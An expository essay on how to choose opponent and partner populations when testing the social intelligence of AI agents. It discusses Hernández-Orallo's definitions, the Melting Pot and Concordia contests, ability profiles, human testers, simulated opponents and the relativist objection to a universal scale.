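The choice of environments matters most, because it decides which agents survive. If each agent were alone in a maze, selection would produce better maze-solvers, but later generations would be no more socially demanding than the first. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues require environments to treat all agents equally, and mention a further option of requiring that one agent's actions can affect the others. But Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo later found it hard to turn the distribution into a procedure for creating social environments.

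As a practical substitute, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose selecting agents by hand. A tester puts existing programs into a multi-agent environment, keeps those that do well, removes those that do badly and adds new ones. The tester then uses programs with a certified level of ability as the population for testing the next level. Since the process doesn't rely on people, it could continue far beyond human ability.

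A certificate of this kind shows only that a program did well among the previous level's agents. If results are intransitive, a program certified at level three may lose to one that failed at level two. Keeping only the best performers would also remove the predictable players needed to test whether an agent can exploit weaknesses.

### Starting with modest opponents

In their 2014 paper, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo suggest a simpler approach, which is to begin with agents that are "not too smart" and raise their level as the results come in, since a tester doesn't know at the start how capable the evaluated agent is. Adaptive school tests choose questions in a similar way, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had already designed a test that adjusts the complexity of its environments to whoever is taking it. The 2014 paper formally defines only non-adaptive tests, so it leaves the details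 of this approach for later work.

Well-matched opponents provide the most information per match, but they make scores harder to compare. If a novice and an expert each face opponents of their own level, both win half their games. The difference in their skill then shows only in the levels of their opponents, so the tester has to measure how far apart those levels are.

That measurement becomes less precise over long distances. Suppose there are eleven levels, each one point above the last on the logistic scale. Estimating each of the ten gaps with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 510 matches, or about 5,100 in total. The standard error of the distance from bottom to top is then 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32. The tester also has to assume that the gaps add up, which they don't if there are cycles.

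A tester can partly avoid this by changing how often each opponent appears without changing how much it counts. The 2014 definition uses weights for how much a line-up matters and separate probabilities for how often the test samples it. For example, a tester could have an agent play 90 games against an expert and ten against a novice, and still give the two averages equal weight. The score then means the same as before, but the result against the expert is more precise. This works only if every evaluated agent plays every kind of opponent, because the formula needs a result for each.

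### Features of a better game

The choice of game limits what a good population can achieve. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo list six features that a better game should have:

1. There are at least two teams with at least two agents each, so agents can both compete and cooperate. With more than two teams, whole teams can also cooperate.
2. Agents affect one another's rewards.
3. Rewards are limited and depend only on what the agents do, so that every slot is equivalent.
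4. There are no easy equilibria that lead all intelligent agents to act alike.
5. The agents move in different kinds of spaces, so they can't specialise in one.
6. Agents can influence which actions are available to others.

The 2014 predator-prey game lacks several of these features. The prey has no teammates, the slots are not equivalent, and there is only one board. Seven-player Diplomacy comes closer because players make and break alliances, affect one another's results, and can force an opponent's unit to retreat, which limits what it can do next. But each country has a different starting position, and the map is always the same.

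The requirement to avoid easy equilibria is the hardest to meet when players are highly capable, because how easy an equilibrium is to find depends on the player. Full-sized two-player poker had no easy equilibrium when the list appeared, yet programs came close to equilibrium play within a few years. A designer can't guarantee that an equilibrium that is hard to find now will stay that way. Allowing alliances may work better, since a player who knows an equilibrium still has to find out which one its partners are following.

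### Melting Pot and Concordia

The test suite Melting Pot is the most developed attempt to choose the other agents systematically. It has more than 50 games and over 250 test scenarios, each of which combines a game with a particular background population. The agents under test, called the "focal population", can train in the game beforehand but not with the background agents. The designers choose how the background agents behave in advance, so the tester knows what they do without having to measure their intelligence.

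The 2023 contest described in *Melting Pot Contest* used this arrangement to test how well agents cooperate with new partners. Entrants trained focal populations for four games, and the organisers tested the final entries in 51 held-back scenarios. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23 teams took part and analyses 26 final entries. Most of these played 80 episodes of each scenario, but the eight weakest played 20. On the scoring scale, 0 matched the worst earlier baseline program and 1 matched the best. The entries averaged about 1.2.

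The winning entry used hand-written rules for each game. Entrants could not train with the background agents, which were held back, but they all knew which four games to prepare for. Holding out the other agents therefore does not guarantee that a test poses an unfamiliar problem.

The score also leaves out how well the background agents do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* informally defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", but the contest ranked entries only by the average reward of the focal agents. In a game about sharing a limited resource, a focal population could raise its score by taking more and leaving less for the background agents. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the two groups' rewards for the top 12 teams and presents the comparison as support for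 using other measures as well.

A 2024 contest applied the same idea to language models using Concordia, a simulation in which agents interact in ordinary language. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* explains that the agents' interests partly conflict, and that the test measures whether an agent finds and uses opportunities for mutual gain with a variety of unfamiliar partners. This measure is closer to the foundation's definition than a score for one side's rewards. The contest is also harder to win with hand-written rules, because they can't cover everything a partner might say.

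### Profiles instead of a single score

Tešić and colleagues tried to identify the abilities behind the Melting Pot scores. The contest organisers had labelled each scenario with up to 16 demands, such as following a convention or forgiving a partner. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicate demands and kept only those associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. This left seven: dealing well with newcomers, playing as a visitor in an established group, time pressure, following conventions, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

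They then fitted a statistical model called a measurement layout to each entry. The model gives the entry a value between 0 and 1 for each of the seven abilities, and another for its "base chance", which describes how well it does when a demand is absent. The model predicts the entry's score in a scenario by multiplying seven numbers, one for each demand. The number is the entry's value for the matching ability if the demand is present, and the base chance if it is absent. Because the numbers are multiplied, strength in one ability does not make up for a lack of another.

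An invented example shows how a less cooperative entry can win. Entry A has a base chance of 0.95, and Entry B has 0.90. For every ability, Entry A has a value of 0.5 and Entry B has 0.7.

| Demands present in the scenario | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| One | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Two | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average of the three | 0.42 | 0.38 |

With no demands, for example, A's predicted score is 0.95⁷, or 0.70. A does better overall because it leads in scenarios that require none of the seven abilities. If every scenario had two demands, B would win easily.

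The real results had a similar pattern. Entries with higher scores had much higher base chances. Some lower-scoring entries were better than some higher-scoring ones at following conventions, reciprocating and dealing with newcomers. The entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or coping with time pressure, possibly because few scenarios required these. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

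This is good evidence that a high contest score does not require strong prosocial abilities. It is weaker evidence that the leaders deliberately exploited the contest, because any generally competent program would also do well where there are no special demands. Tešić and colleagues also mention this explanation.

The profiles also have limits. Some labels, such as teaching and sanctioning, always occurred together, so the model could not separate their effects. It did not account for differences between the games either. If one game supplies most of the scenarios that require reciprocity, an entry that plays that game badly for any reason will seem to lack reciprocity.

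The model predicted scores more accurately than a simple average did for most entries, but it predicted poorly for several, and the published profiles leave those entries out. The researchers tested the model on randomly chosen blocks of five episodes and fitted it to other blocks from the same scenarios, so its success does not show that a profile can predict results in a new scenario.

Profiles also don't solve the circular problem for highly capable agents. A label records whether a scenario requires an ability, but not how much of it, so following the convention of a simple scripted agent counts as the same demand as working out the convention of a subtle one. Once every entry can meet the simple demands, all the ability values will approach 1.

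### Fixed and human populations

Scores against a fixed population stay comparable until agents outgrow it or learn its behaviour. The Melting Pot entries scored higher on average than the best earlier baseline, but that baseline is not a maximum, so scores can still rise. It is harder to notice when agents have learned the population. A held-out population stops being unfamiliar once its behaviour becomes public or developers have tested enough versions of their agents against it to find out what works. After that, a rising score may mean only that agents have become better with these particular partners.

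Replacing the population solves this, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. A tester can run the old and new populations side by side and use the results of agents tested against both to convert one score into the other. The right conversion may differ between agents, though. An agent that does well by exploiting novices will lose more from a switch to experts than one that plays safely, so a single formula would be wrong for both.

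Developers cannot easily memorize how people play, and people are the partners many systems will have in practice. However, testing with people takes a lot of time. Even against perfectly matched players, a standard error of 0.1 requires 400 matches. At 15 minutes each, that is 100 hours of human play per system, or 1,000 hours for ten systems.

Human partners also vary from person to person and from year to year. People who have worked with AI systems may learn to compensate for the systems' habits, so a later system may score higher with the same kind of volunteers even if it is no better. Testers can limit this problem by including an old system in every new round, since a rise in its score probably means the people have changed.

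### Test cases that simulate the agent

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe warned that measures of general intelligence may fail to capture social intelligence. A 2021 proposal argues that the same problem affects many other parts of intelligence. To address it, the proposal draws test cases from an extended domain, in which a test case can simulate the agent being tested.

An ordinary test case receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. An extended test case can also run a copy of the agent to find out what it would do in a given situation. The agent needs no changes, since it still receives only observations and rewards.

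In matching pennies, for example, the test case runs a copy of the agent with the same history before each round, then plays the side of the coin that beats the copy's choice. An agent that follows a fixed rule loses every round, however complicated the rule, but an agent that chooses at random breaks even, as long as the copy's random choices are independent of the agent's own.

In such a test, the other player's predictions come from the evaluated agent itself, so that player improves whenever the agent does, and the agent can't outgrow it. The tester also doesn't need to know how capable the other player is, which avoids a large part of the circular problem.

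However, a simulated opponent does not restore a common scale. In matching pennies, a beginner and an expert who both follow fixed rules lose every round to such an opponent, while a coin-tossing program does better than either. A cooperative partner built from a copy shares the agent's private conventions, so the test can't show how the agent would cope with a stranger. The tester also has to run and reset copies of the agent, which many developers may not allow, and every question about what the agent would do requires another run. Extended test cases are therefore more useful for finding out whether an agent is predictable than for replacing a varied population.

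### The relativist position

All these remedies aim to keep the measurement the same while the agents change. A relativist would object that there is no single quantity to measure. The 2014 definition includes the population in its formula, and Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo call social intelligence a "relative" property. In the invented example with a novice and an expert as opponents, Agent A scored higher when novices were common and Agent B scored higher when experts were. Once we know how each agent does against both opponents, the relativist would say, there is nothing more to learn about which is better in general.

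On this view, a tester who replaces the population starts a new measurement rather than repairing the old one. A test that has reached its ceiling still measures performance among that particular population, but it no longer separates the agents that people want to compare. Keeping the population is the only way to measure the same quantity every year, but testers must eventually change it if they want to separate the best current agents.

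This position is largely right about scores, but some comparisons do not depend on the population's exact make-up. If one agent gets a higher reward than another in every line-up, it has the higher total however the tester weights the line-ups. A tester can check for such a lead with any given set of opponents, and the lead is more informative than a higher average.

The relativist can correctly reply that no such lead holds over all possible opponents. In most games, somebody could write an opponent that recognises the weaker agent's usual opening and gives up at once, but few people would want such an opponent in a test. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo doubt that a test could use the set of all possible agents, and suggest measuring social intelligence relative to a smaller, well-defined set.

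The purpose of a test can determine which other agents to include. A company that wants a system to handle complaints can test it with a representative sample of the company's customers, without knowing how socially intelligent they are. The circular problem arises only for someone who wants a universal scale. The company still has to update its sample as its customers change, perhaps often if more of them send AI agents to complain on their behalf.
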